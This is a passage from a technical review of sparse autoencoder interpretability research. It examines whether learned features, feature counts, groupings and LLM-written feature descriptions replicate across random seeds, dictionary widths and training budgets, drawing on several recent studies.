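The plots by Song and colleagues somewhat exaggerate the trend because they use the lower of the two frequencies in each matched pair, so a frequent latent that is badly matched to a rare one is counted as rare. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents had counterparts in all their other runs and the least frequent had none, but a significant number of the unmatched latents were active more often, on average, than the ones that always came back.

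### When a dictionary has to be unique

There is a theoretical argument for expecting agreement. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem by Hillar and Sommer (2015) on when data determines a sparse dictionary uniquely. Let $A$ be the matrix of decoder vectors from one run, and call a code $f$ (the list of latent values) $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero. The theorem needs the spark condition, which requires that different sparse codes never give the same reconstruction:

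$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } f, f'$$

For example, this fails if $k = 2$ and four decoder vectors satisfy $a_1 + a_2 = a_3 + a_4$, because an activation equal to that sum could come from latents 1 and 2 or from latents 3 and 4. In general, the condition holds exactly when every set of $2k$ decoder vectors is linearly independent. Pythia's activations have 768 dimensions, so the condition can't hold for any $k$ above 384.

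Now suppose two runs give dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ that both satisfy the condition, and both reconstruct the same data perfectly with $k$-sparse codes. If the data is varied enough, the theorem says that

$$A' = APD$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $D$ rescales them. The two runs have then found the same features, apart from numbering and length (and possibly sign).

For a TopK SAE, Song and colleagues turn this into three requirements:

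1. Each code has at most $k$ active latents. TopK guarantees this.
2. Reconstruction error is close to zero on sufficiently varied data.
3. Codes survive a round trip, meaning that if one decodes a sparse code and encodes the result, the same code comes back.

The third requirement implies the spark condition. If two codes gave the same activation, the encoder would have to return both from that one input. It returns only one code per input, so the two codes must be the same.

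Real SAEs leave some reconstruction error, and the requirement that codes be "sufficiently varied" is very demanding. The theorem guarantees uniqueness for a suitable set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ codes, where $F$ is the number of latents and $k$ is the number active at a time. For 16,384 latents with 20 active, that comes to about $10^{133}$ codes. This number is sufficient but not necessary. In the small synthetic test with 16 features, 3 active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 codes, yet TopK SAEs reached 0.97 against the true features with only 50,000 random examples. So the theorem shows that a unique answer is possible with more features than dimensions, which some earlier work had doubted, but not that a language model's activations have one. Song and colleagues therefore treat high PW-MCC on real activations as empirical evidence of approximate consistency, not as a consequence of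 the theorem.

### Too many latents, too few, and rare features

A real dictionary is unlikely to have exactly as many latents as the model has features. The synthetic test described earlier had too many latents, and recovery of the true features stayed high (0.95) but agreement between runs fell to 0.77. When Song and colleagues used too few, with 80 latents for 800 features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs to 0.60.

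The second pair of scores is weaker than it looks. In a nearly identical test on 20-dimensional data, the scores were 0.74 and 0.62. By a rough calculation, random directions would score about 0.65 and 0.5 on that test, so SAEs that are far too narrow seem to have done only a little better than chance.

The frequency effect also appears in synthetic data. Song and colleagues split 800 features into ten groups, made some groups much more common than others, and trained SAEs with 80 latents. The number of latents a group received grew as its frequency to the power of about 1.3, so a group twice as common got roughly two and a half times as many latents. A single dictionary can have more latents than it needs for common patterns and far too few for rare ones. This may also explain part of the effect of width, because if the extra latents in a wider dictionary mostly go to rarer patterns, they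 will lower the share of features that come back even if the common ones are as stable as before.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic synthetic test in 768 dimensions, where chance scores are low. They had about 60 true directions active at a time and varied the total number of true directions. When all directions were equally common, the average cosine between learned and true directions was as follows.

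| Number of true directions | ReLU | TopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| about 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| about 6,000 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| about 9,000 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| about 12,000 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Random directions would score about 0.16 in the last row, so TopK SAEs had learned almost nothing there. Recovery was also worse when some directions were much more common than others. Choi and colleagues think this sensitivity may explain why some synthetic studies report that SAEs recover the true features and others report that they don't. They point out that nobody knows which setting best resembles a real model.

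They also found that agreement between seeds correlated strongly with recovery of the true dictionary (0.90 across methods and settings). This supports using agreement as a stand-in for recovery when the true dictionary is unknown, at least for data that consists of sparse sums of fixed directions.

### How much training data agreement takes

The lag that Liu found between reconstruction and agreement also appears when the amount of data varies. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE of the same design trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was modestly worse than the reference at 5 million tokens and generally very close to it at 25 and 50 million, but the features did not match the reference as closely. The table shows the share of latents on Gemma-2-2B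 that matched the reference under the strict rule with a cut-off of 0.7.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens had learned a dictionary related to the reference. For 67 per cent of its latents, the encoder and decoder matchings picked the same counterpart in the reference, and the average decoder cosine was 0.45. Most latents seem to have been partway towards a recognizable counterpart.

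Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will find the same features as one trained on all of it. Four conditions have to hold:

- Both runs minimize the same objective.
- Both samples represent the same underlying data.
- Training actually gets close to the best solution.
- The best solution is unique up to reordering.

These conditions help clarify the disagreement about seeds. Song and colleagues use a theorem about the last condition, while Paulo and Belrose blame local minima, which would violate the third. There could be a unique best dictionary that ordinary training rarely reaches.

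Two things limit what one can conclude from the percentages. First, Ghosh and colleagues don't compare two SAEs that were both trained on 500 million tokens, so we don't know how much overlap to expect when the budget is the same. If two such SAEs shared only 40 per cent of their latents, 29 per cent would be most of the overlap one could expect. Second, the SAEs trained on different budgets may have started from the same weights. In two of three example pairs from the ReLU SAEs, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would almost never happen with independent starting weights. If the starting weights were the same, the percentages overstate how many latents would come back with a new seed.

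### Is TopK more stable or less?

The results for TopK appear to contradict each other. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than ReLU with an L1 penalty, with fewer than half of its features coming back, while Song and colleagues found it the most stable of seven variants, with a score of about 0.8.

Part of the gap arises because 42 per cent is a share and 0.8 is an average, but we can roughly convert between them. In Song and colleagues' results for one TopK pair on Pythia, 83 per cent of matched feature pairs have a cosine similarity above 0.58. Since the average is 0.82, at least about 54 per cent must be above 0.7. The share comparable to 42 per cent is therefore between about 54 and 83 per cent, and it would be somewhat lower if the encoders also had to match.

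The conversion also works in the other direction. In the main pair trained by Paulo and Belrose, even the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, so the average over all latents must be lower. The comparison with 0.82 isn't exact, because their average mixes encoder and decoder cosines. The choice of measure therefore explains much of the apparent gap, but probably not all of it.

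Other differences in the set-ups favour the higher score. Song and colleagues used half as many latents and chose the number of active latents to maximize agreement. They also worked on the residual stream rather than an MLP output, although it isn't clear how much this matters. However, Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens, which favours their score. It seems fair to treat 0.82 as what a fairly narrow TopK dictionary can achieve when tuned for agreement, and 42 per cent as what a wider one might achieve without that tuning.

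The ranking of TopK and ReLU is harder to reconcile, but the choice of measure could matter here too. Suppose half the latents in a ReLU dictionary match almost perfectly and the other half are dead, while every latent in a TopK dictionary matches at 0.65. The ReLU dictionary then has the higher share above 0.7 (50 per cent against none), but the TopK dictionary has the higher average (0.65 against about 0.5). The real dictionaries aren't this extreme, but the standard ReLU SAEs that Song and colleagues trained did have many dead or almost dead latents, and the distribution of their similarity scores peaked at zero. An average over living latents would show how much of TopK's lead comes from this, but Song and colleagues don't report one.

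The later evidence tends to favour ReLU when the dictionary is wide or the data is limited. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, ReLU held up better than TopK as the number of directions grew, and in Ghosh and colleagues' results on Gemma, it did better than BatchTopK at every budget. Neither result is conclusive for well-tuned, fully trained TopK SAEs. A researcher who wants a stable dictionary would do better to measure agreement for the exact configuration than to rely on the architecture alone.

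### A dictionary with 15 latents

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used very small SAEs to sort the steps in a model's written reasoning into categories. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained TopK SAEs with 5 to 50 latents, so that each latent would stand for a type of step. To test stability, they trained a 15-latent SAE five times with different seeds on ORZ-7B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. Across the ten pairs of runs, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3 per cent) had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The mean cosine similarity was 0.89.

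Venhoff and colleagues contrast this with the 30 per cent for large SAEs and attribute the difference to dictionary size. That fits the effect of width described above, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the narrow dictionaries in the synthetic tests agreed poorly. Those dictionaries had too few latents for the number of features, and the true features were equally common and pointed in random directions, so nothing would lead two runs to learn the same 80 out of 800. Averaged sentence activations probably vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which SAEs trained from different seeds will tend to find. The SAE works here more like a clustering method, which is also how Venhoff and colleagues describe it.

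The test supports the taxonomy for the one model and size tested. It gives little evidence about whether a dictionary with thousands of latents could be as stable, or whether 15 is the right number of categories. A taxonomy with 10 or 20 categories might replicate just as well.

### Training for agreement

Some researchers try to build consistency into the training method. Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs in 2025. Choi and colleagues describe these as requiring each decoder vector to lie within the convex hull of the activation data, which means it must be a weighted average of real activations. This rules out many of the directions that runs with different seeds could otherwise learn. Song and colleagues note that the constraint may reduce representational power, since a useful direction could lie outside the hull.

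Mutual Feature Regularization, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes the more direct approach of training SAEs with different seeds together and pushing them to align. This may well produce better features, but agreement between two SAEs trained to agree isn't evidence of replication. A fair test would repeat the whole joint procedure with new seeds and compare the results of the two runs.

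Choi and colleagues instead target the encoder. A normal SAE computes its code in one quick pass, and this code is often not the best one for the current dictionary. In one of their synthetic tests, they kept a trained ReLU dictionary fixed and found the best code for each input separately. The correlation between estimated and true coefficients rose from 0.83 to 0.98. They suspect that updating the dictionary on the basis of poor codes is one reason why seeds diverge. Their method, ConSDL, therefore has no encoder. For each batch it does the following:

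1. Starting from the current dictionary, it searches for the sparse non-negative code that best reconstructs each activation, with an L1 penalty.
2. It keeps the latents that this code selected and refits their values without the penalty, to undo its shrinking effect.
3. It updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, and penalizes pairs of decoder vectors that are active on the same input and nearly parallel.

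In all 16 synthetic settings, ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly, including those where other methods failed. On real activations from two vision models and two language models, it improved agreement between seeds by 17.6 per cent for dictionaries and 35.9 per cent for coefficients, relative to the average of six other SAE methods. The gain over the best of the six must therefore be smaller. ConSDL also solves an optimization problem for every input, which takes more computation than one pass through an encoder.

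The synthetic result matters more, because agreement is easy to increase in ways that have nothing to do with the base model, the extreme case being to give every run the same seed. A method that raises agreement and also recovers known features has passed a test that a tightly constrained method could fail. But the synthetic data consists of sparse sums of fixed directions, exactly as ConSDL assumes, and real activations may not have that structure.

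### One decomposition among many, or an engineering goal?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up activation space, rather than a list of the features the model uses. This matters because researchers have hoped to enumerate all of a model's features and then check properties such as whether it will ever lie. That would require a dictionary that leaves out nothing relevant, yet about 35 per cent of latents turned up in only one of nine runs, and many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. The best evidence for their view is that larger dictionaries agree less between runs. If SAEs were converging on a fixed inventory, one might expect larger dictionaries to agree more, because they have room for more of it.

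Paulo and Belrose's widest SAEs may have overlapped less because they were the furthest from fully trained. The comparison used the same number of training tokens at every width, but a wider dictionary has more rare features to learn from the same data, and agreement rises with training. None of these studies has tested this explanation by increasing the training data along with the width. If overlap still fell, it would be much harder to believe in a single inventory of features.

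Song and colleagues argue that it makes sense to measure and improve feature agreement, because on the same model and data it ranged from 0.47 to 0.82 depending on choices that researchers control. They don't claim that every feature can be made universal. Even someone who regards features as a convenient decomposition should want the same ones to come back, because an explanation of how features work together is hard to check if the features change with every run. Both views can be right, since a decomposition can be stable without being the only good one.

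They differ more in what they recommend doing about rare features. Song and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for agreement could favour common patterns over rare ones that matter, such as features for languages with little training data. This may be acceptable in an account of a model's typical behaviour. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction, and that unstable ones carry little individually, even where the subspaces they span come back. But someone auditing a model for an unusual behaviour may be looking for a feature that is active twice in a million tokens, and a single run is a poor guide to which features that rare the next run will contain.

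## Does the pipeline find the same number of features and the same groups?

The number of latents in a run is almost no evidence of replication, because the researcher sets it before training. Two training runs of an SAE with 16,384 latents will both return 16,384 latents, even if the second run learned from random noise. A count is informative only if it could have come out differently, as with the number of latents that are ever active or the number of distinct features in a pool of many runs. Some pipelines also sort features into groups, and the number of groups may vary too.

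### Counts that can vary

The most basic of these counts is the number of live latents, but researchers use different rules for deciding when a latent is dead. During training, Gerasimov and colleagues treat a latent as dead after more than 20 batches without activity, or about 164,000 tokens. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) train SAEs on text embeddings, each a single vector that represents a whole text, and wait for 512 batches, or about a million embeddings. A latent that is active on one input in a million has an 85 per cent chance of staying inactive through the first window but only a 35 per cent chance through the second. Both teams use these rules to decide which latents need extra help during training. For a published count, it would be better to use a fixed held-out sample and state its size.

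*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead uses the weights, counting a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1. The similarities form two separate groups, so the exact threshold hardly matters. But a latent could pass this test and never activate on a given body of text, so the two kinds of definition can give different counts.

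Live latents can also be near-copies of each other. Choi and colleagues therefore measure dictionary utilization, the share of latents that are neither dead nor duplicated. This share is a better guide to how much a run has learned, but it requires a second cut-off for what counts as a duplicate.

One could also count only the features whose descriptions score well, but the count then depends heavily on the cut-off. When Paulo and Belrose scored the descriptions in their SAEs with 32,768 latents, a quarter scored below 0.62 and another quarter above 0.8. The same run therefore has about 24,600 well-described features if the cut-off is 0.62, but only 8,200 if it is 0.8. Two runs can easily agree on such a count without sharing many features, since they only need a similar spread of scores.

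The number of features that recur can vary widely even when the number of latents stays the same. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trained SAEs on a billion tokens, about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active latents per token, about 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. The paper plots this share for all latents and for live ones only, so readers can check how much dead latents contribute to the result.

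### How the pool grows with each new run

Counting distinct features over many runs gives a better indication of how many features there are to find. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs that differed only in their starting weights, and matched latents between all 36 pairs. For every subset of the nine, they took each run in turn as the base and counted its latents that had no counterpart in any other run of the subset. About 58 per cent of latents occur only in the base run when the subset has two runs, falling to about 35 per cent when it has all nine.

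This decline is very slow. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of having a counterpart in any other run, only about 1 per cent would remain unmatched after eight comparisons. So some latents must be much more likely than others to have a counterpart, and a large share hardly ever have one.

The same figures give a rough size for the pool. On average, the share of latents that occur only in the base run equals the share of one more run's features that are new. The first run adds 32,768 features, the second about 19,000 and the ninth about 11,500. After nine runs the pool must hold between 130,000 and 180,000 features, or four to five and a half times the width of one dictionary.

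Paulo and Belrose fitted the declining share with a power law, and found that it fits significantly better with a constant added:

$$u(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c$$

Here $u(n)$ is the share of latents that occur only in the base run when there are $n$ runs. If $c$ is above zero, every further run adds at least $cF$ new features, so the pool grows without limit. Nine runs are weak evidence for unlimited growth, especially since the points on the curve all come from the same nine SAEs and so aren't independent. It is safer to conclude only that the pool was still growing fast after nine runs.

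Gerasimov and colleagues had 96 runs, each with 16,384 latents. Their matching rule is looser and uses only the decoder, but about 10 per cent of latents, or about 1,600 per run, still reappeared in at most 4 of the 95 other runs. Even if each of these unstable features occurred in five runs, the 96 runs together would contain about 31,000 distinct ones, nearly twice the width of a single dictionary. The unstable share fell at first with longer training, but levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens.

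The choice of SAE variant has a much larger effect on how fast the pool grows. At about the same sparsity, a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had an unstable share of only 0.3 per cent, or roughly 50 latents per run, though it explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations compared with 89 per cent for TopK. Both variants were trained on the same layer of the same model, so the size of the pool can't simply be the number of features in that layer.

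Pooling also requires removing duplicates. Gerasimov and colleagues do this greedily, treating two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Suppose A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. If the procedure starts with B, it keeps only B, but if it starts with A, it discards B and keeps both A and C. A pooled count therefore depends on the order in which features are processed as well as on the cut-off.

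One result suggests that much of the pool consists of alternatives. Gerasimov and colleagues took the 16,384 most recurrent features from the pool, used them as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, so good reconstruction doesn't require everything in the pool. Directions that recur less often may still be useful, though, since the training moved some features back towards them.

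### Splitting, absorption and composite features

A pool can also grow because different runs divide the same concepts more or less finely. Peng and colleagues give an example of this feature splitting from their SAEs on Google's Gemini embeddings. In the SAE with 512 latents, a single latent was active on nearly all words starting with "a", including 96 per cent of those starting with "ab", 88 per cent of those starting with "ap" and 99 per cent of those starting with "as". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, three new latents covered most of those groups, and a general "a" latent was active on only 24, 34 and 39 per cent of the same words.

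These gaps in the general latent are an example of feature absorption. The count has gone from one latent to four, although the embedding model hasn't changed. The description "words that start with a" would also be wrong for the second general latent, even though it was nearly right for the first.

Leask and colleagues used this kind of variation in 2025 to argue that SAE latents are not canonical units, meaning that there is no single basic set for dictionaries to converge on. Their stitching experiments moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, adding it should improve the reconstruction. If it covers something that the smaller SAE already represents, it should only be useful as a replacement for the old latent. Gerasimov and colleagues summarize the results as showing that features vary with dictionary size and can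 be merged across dictionaries. A wider dictionary can therefore have more latents both because it captures new information and because it divides the old information differently, and the raw count doesn't separate the two.

Leask and colleagues also trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on another SAE's decoder vectors. If a latent's decoder vector is a sparse sum of other directions, the latent isn't a basic unit. For example, a latent for John Coltrane might break down into directions for jazz, the saxophone and famous people. Paulo and Belrose cite these experiments as evidence that SAE features are not atomic. But somebody also has to choose the meta-SAE's width, so the number of parts it finds depends on that choice, just as the number of latents in the original SAE depends on its width.

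We should expect SAEs to learn composite latents. If a tree and a pavement nearly always appear together, one latent for the pair uses less of the sparsity budget than two. A composite latent can therefore summarize the training data efficiently without being a unit of the model.

### Do features survive in wider dictionaries?

Peng and colleagues make the most developed case that a true number of features could exist. They assume that every embedding is an exact sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ atomic directions, and that these directions are distinct enough that only one sparse sum produces each embedding. They prove that, if the data is varied enough, any other dictionary that describes every input exactly must be less economical. For example, a dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions would need at least $2K$ active at once on some input. Unlike the uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues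 adapted, this result doesn't require the other dictionary to have the right number of directions. If their assumptions hold, $M$ is the true number of features.

A second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too narrow. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms in order from most to least common. A nearly optimal dictionary with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ whenever

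$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

for some constant $C$. The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. Wider dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones, rather than start again at every width. The guarantee is fairly weak, since if frequency falls with the square of an atom's rank, quadrupling the width only doubles the number of atoms that are sure to be recovered. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than that.

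To test the prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents, and looked for features that had a match in every wider one. They also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a new seed. Two features match if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each feature can match at most one feature in the other SAE.

| Latents | Matched across seeds at the same width | Matched in every wider SAE | Number of wider SAEs |
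| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) | 8 |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) | 5 |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) | 2 |

As the dictionary gets wider, a smaller share of features replicates across seeds, but the number that replicate keeps rising. From 4,096 to 32,768 latents, an eightfold increase, the number of replicated features grows fivefold. If there is a fixed total number of features, these SAEs don't seem to have come near it.

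In the smallest dictionary, at least 167 of the 512 latents replicated with a new seed but didn't persist in every wider SAE. A test that varied only the seed would have missed that these latents are reproducible only at certain widths. Peng and colleagues suspect that many such latents are "molecules", blends of atoms that a wider dictionary has room to separate. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent SAE was active on both mathematical transformations and the Transformers film franchise, which had separate latents in the widest SAE.

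The persistence figures aren't comparable from row to row, because a latent in the smallest SAE has to match in eight others, while a latent in the 32,768-latent SAE has to match in only two. But the figures do replicate. When Peng and colleagues started from the SAEs with new seeds, the persistent shares were 57.2, 72.7 and 48.8 per cent.

They also found that splitting can reverse. The general "a" feature became harder to recover as width increased, then easier again in the widest SAEs. This effect disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest ones, so some apparent splitting may come from too tight a sparsity limit. But loosening the limit also lowered persistence, which fell to 43.2, 58.7 and 39.3 per cent in the three Gemini SAEs with 128 active latents.

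These results suggest that some features persist when the width changes. It is less clear whether the others are lost simply because they are too rare. In the embedding SAEs, frequency predicted well which features persisted. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen persistent feature is more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one, was between 0.80 and 0.92 at the three widths from 16,384 to 65,536. But in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, frequency alone predicted stability across seeds with an AUC of only 0.61. Adding other statistics from a single run raised this to 0.87, and one of them, neighbour crowding, reached at least 0.81 alone. Rarity may therefore explain much of what is lost between widths in embedding models but considerably less of the disagreement between seeds elsewhere.

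### When the discovery is a group

Some pipelines report groups of latents, such as the latents that tend to be active on legal text. Two runs can produce the same number of groups but put different latents in them. One way to measure this difference is to pair up the groups from the two runs and calculate the Jaccard overlap of their members.

Suppose run 1 sorts twelve items into two groups, 1–6 and 7–12, and run 2 does the same but swaps items 6 and 7. The runs agree on the number of groups. Each group shares five members with its counterpart, and the two together contain seven distinct items, so the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. This score makes the agreement look better than it is, because with two groups of six in each run, even the worst possible regrouping leaves an overlap of 0.33 between matched groups.

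The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for chance by looking at pairs of items. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that both runs put in the same group, $P$ the number that run 1 puts together, and $Q$ the number that run 2 puts together. For $n$ items,

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\frac{1}{2}(P+Q) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{PQ}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

where $E$ is the value of $S$ to expect by chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. In the example, each run puts 30 of the 66 possible pairs together. Twenty of those pairs are together in both runs, and chance alone would give 13.6. The ARI is therefore 6.4/16.4, or 0.39. It is so much lower than the Jaccard overlap because moving one item separates it from all five of its former companions.

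Now suppose that run 2 keeps 1–6 together but splits the other group into 7–9 and 10–12. It now has three groups instead of two, but the ARI is 0.72. By this measure, run 2 is a better replication here than in the previous example, where the number of groups matched.

The ARI may barely change when a small group breaks up, because it is computed over pairs of latents. A group of 100 latents contains 4,950 pairs, and a group of four contains only six. Anyone interested in a particular small group should report its Jaccard overlap as well.

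Both measures also require the same items in both runs. If the second run retrains the SAE, one has to match the new latents to the old ones before comparing groups. With 42 per cent of latents shared, the ARI would cover only those, and could be high even though most latents had no counterpart. Grouping texts instead of latents avoids this problem, because the texts stay the same when the SAE changes.

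### Do researchers rerun their groupings?

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) tested whether their feature groups were stable in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*. They took 2,048 features from a published GPT-2 SAE, turned each into a graph of the tokens that often occur near its strong activations, and sorted the graphs into ten groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. They then varied the settings for building the graphs, using the ARI as one of two measures of agreement, and also repeated the clustering with different k-means seeds. They report that the groups were stable.

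This supports only the last steps of the pipeline. K-means needs the number of groups in advance, so the count was ten every time. The SAE also stayed the same. Their standard setting keeps the best of 20 random starts, which removes much of the effect of the seed.

Stable groups needn't be very informative either. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues measured purity, the share of features whose type (such as mainly letters or mainly symbols) is the most common in their group. Their graph method scored 0.760, compared with 0.754 for grouping by decoder similarity and 0.854 for grouping by simple token counts. In the decoder-based grouping, the symbol-dominated groups also had a purity of 0.754, which suggests that symbols dominated every group. If so, putting all the features into a single group would also have scored 0.754. But the graph method found groups of mainly alphabetic features that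 the decoder-based grouping missed, so the content of the groups depends on which kind of similarity a researcher chooses.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, wanted to predict what a language model would learn from a dataset of preferred and rejected responses. Because single latents can be too fine-grained, they clustered latents by their activity, for example by grouping those that tend to be active on the same prompts. Since these clusters depend on the dataset as well as the SAE, different data could change them even with the same SAE.

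Bhalla and colleagues check whether the effects are stable, but not whether the clusters are. They recompute each association between a response cluster and a set of examples on two halves of the data, and keep it if both halves give the same sign. This is a lenient test, since a purely random association would pass it half the time. They have stronger evidence that the clusters are useful. In one of their two analyses, the changes predicted from the data explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the changes observed after training. But a different set of clusters might have predicted the changes just as well, so this isn't evidence that a second run would return the same clusters.

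*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) compares groupings from two methods. It groups tokens in context by their susceptibilities, roughly how strongly parts of the model respond to small shifts in the data, and gets 510 clusters. Of these, 259 have a matching SAE feature, one that is active on at least 80 per cent of the sampled contexts in the cluster. Almost all the matching features were active on less than 5 per cent of contexts from other, randomly chosen clusters, so chance can't explain the matches. The other 251 clusters may still be real, because an SAE could split a cluster among three features, none of which reaches 80 per cent.

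A count can depend greatly on what is treated as a repeat, as an example from outside interpretability shows. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked clinical notes written by AI tools and confirmed 618 findings, some of which described the same error. When a language model grouped findings that a single correction would fix, about 265 distinct errors remained. Grouping findings by the similarity of their descriptions gave between 352 and 529. The findings were the same each time, so anyone who reports how many distinct features a pipeline found should also publish the rule used to merge them.

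Human researchers and automated pipelines can disagree even more about groups. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, studied attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other and the model's answer to a prompt. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their pipeline assigned 458 features to eight groups, called supernodes, while a published human annotation assigned 21 features to five. Even if the pipeline had included all 21, the Jaccard overlap between the two sets would be only 0.05.

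The number of functional roles in these graphs also depends partly on what researchers choose. Birardi and Paulo sort features into four roles, such as detecting a particular word or promoting a particular output. When they later clustered the underlying measurements, they found a finer structure, and they describe the four roles as deliberately coarse.

The two groupings nevertheless worked almost equally well in an intervention. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for another state and amplified those for Texas, to see whether the model would switch its answer to Austin. It did so for 40 of 49 states with the pipeline's groups and for 38 with the human ones, but for none with random features. The two results are not fully independent, because the human annotation covered only the Dallas prompt and the features for the other 49 states came from the pipeline in both cases. Still, the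 two groups of Texas features had nearly the same effect even though they hardly overlapped.

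## Do the explanations and their scores replicate?

Most people who use a list of features read the descriptions and never look at the vectors. A pipeline can pass or fail three separate tests of whether its descriptions and scores replicate. A matched feature should get the same description in a new run, a description should get the same score when someone scores it again, and the same features should rank as most interpretable each time.

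### Four ways to score a description

Bills and colleagues introduced the method of having one language model test another's descriptions in 2023, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, where they applied it to single neurons. Van der Ben and colleagues compare four versions of this for SAE latents:

- Simulation is the original version. The scorer predicts how strongly the latent is active on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Perfect predictions score 1 and useless ones about 0.
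- Detection asks the scorer to separate texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. The score is the AUC for telling the two kinds of text apart, so guessing gives 0.5.
- Fuzzing highlights some of the tokens in a text and asks whether the highlighting is right. It is also an AUC.
- Purity starts from the concept. The scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score (average precision) is high if the texts that express it are also the ones on which the latent is most active.

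Detection and fuzzing come from Paulo et al. (2024), and purity comes from FADE, a framework by Puri et al. (2025).

Detection scores can be very coarse. Van der Ben and colleagues use ten activating and ten non-activating texts per latent, and the scorer answers yes or no for each. The AUC is the average of the scorer's accuracy on the two kinds of text, so it changes in steps of 0.05, and a latent that scores 0.65 has one more correct answer than a latent that scores 0.60.

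### Does a matched feature get the same description?

Song and colleagues tested this on two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M that differed only in the seed. They paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm and had GPT-4.1 describe each latent from the ten texts that activated it most strongly. GPT-4.1 then rated, from 1 to 10, how similar the two descriptions in a pair were. The table shows the average rating for 20 sampled pairs at each level of decoder similarity.

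| Cosine similarity of the pair | Number of pairs | Similarity of descriptions (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

Latents that point in similar directions clearly tend to get similar descriptions. Weighting each row by its number of pairs gives an average rating of about 7.5 for the whole dictionary. But the last row covers 83 per cent of the pairs and runs from fairly loose matches to nearly identical ones, so we can't tell from the table whether descriptions still agree at the usual cut-off of 0.7. A rating of 8.3 could be an average of many 10s and a few 3s. Splitting that row into four or five and sampling more than 20 pairs from each would help.

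GPT-4.1 both wrote the descriptions and rated their similarity. If it tends to use stock phrases for features it can't explain, it may also rate two descriptions that share those phrases as similar. Using a rater from another model family would be an easy way to check this.

Vague descriptions are a more general problem. "Punctuation marks" or "formal or technical documents" could describe hundreds of latents, and two quite different latents with the same vague description will look like a perfect match. If 30 per cent of the descriptions in each run were some version of "punctuation marks" and the rest were specific, 9 per cent of randomly chosen pairs would have matching descriptions even if no feature had replicated.

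The remedy is a mismatched-pair baseline, made by shuffling the pairs and rating the similarity of descriptions that belong to unrelated latents. Song and colleagues' first row partly serves as one, since a cosine of 0.1 is about as low as a best match gets. Its rating of 1.7 suggests that GPT-4.1 can recognize unrelated descriptions. But those 34 pairs were left over after the algorithm had matched everything else, so they may not be typical. If such latents tend to get odd, narrow descriptions, random pairs from the whole dictionary would look more alike than these do.

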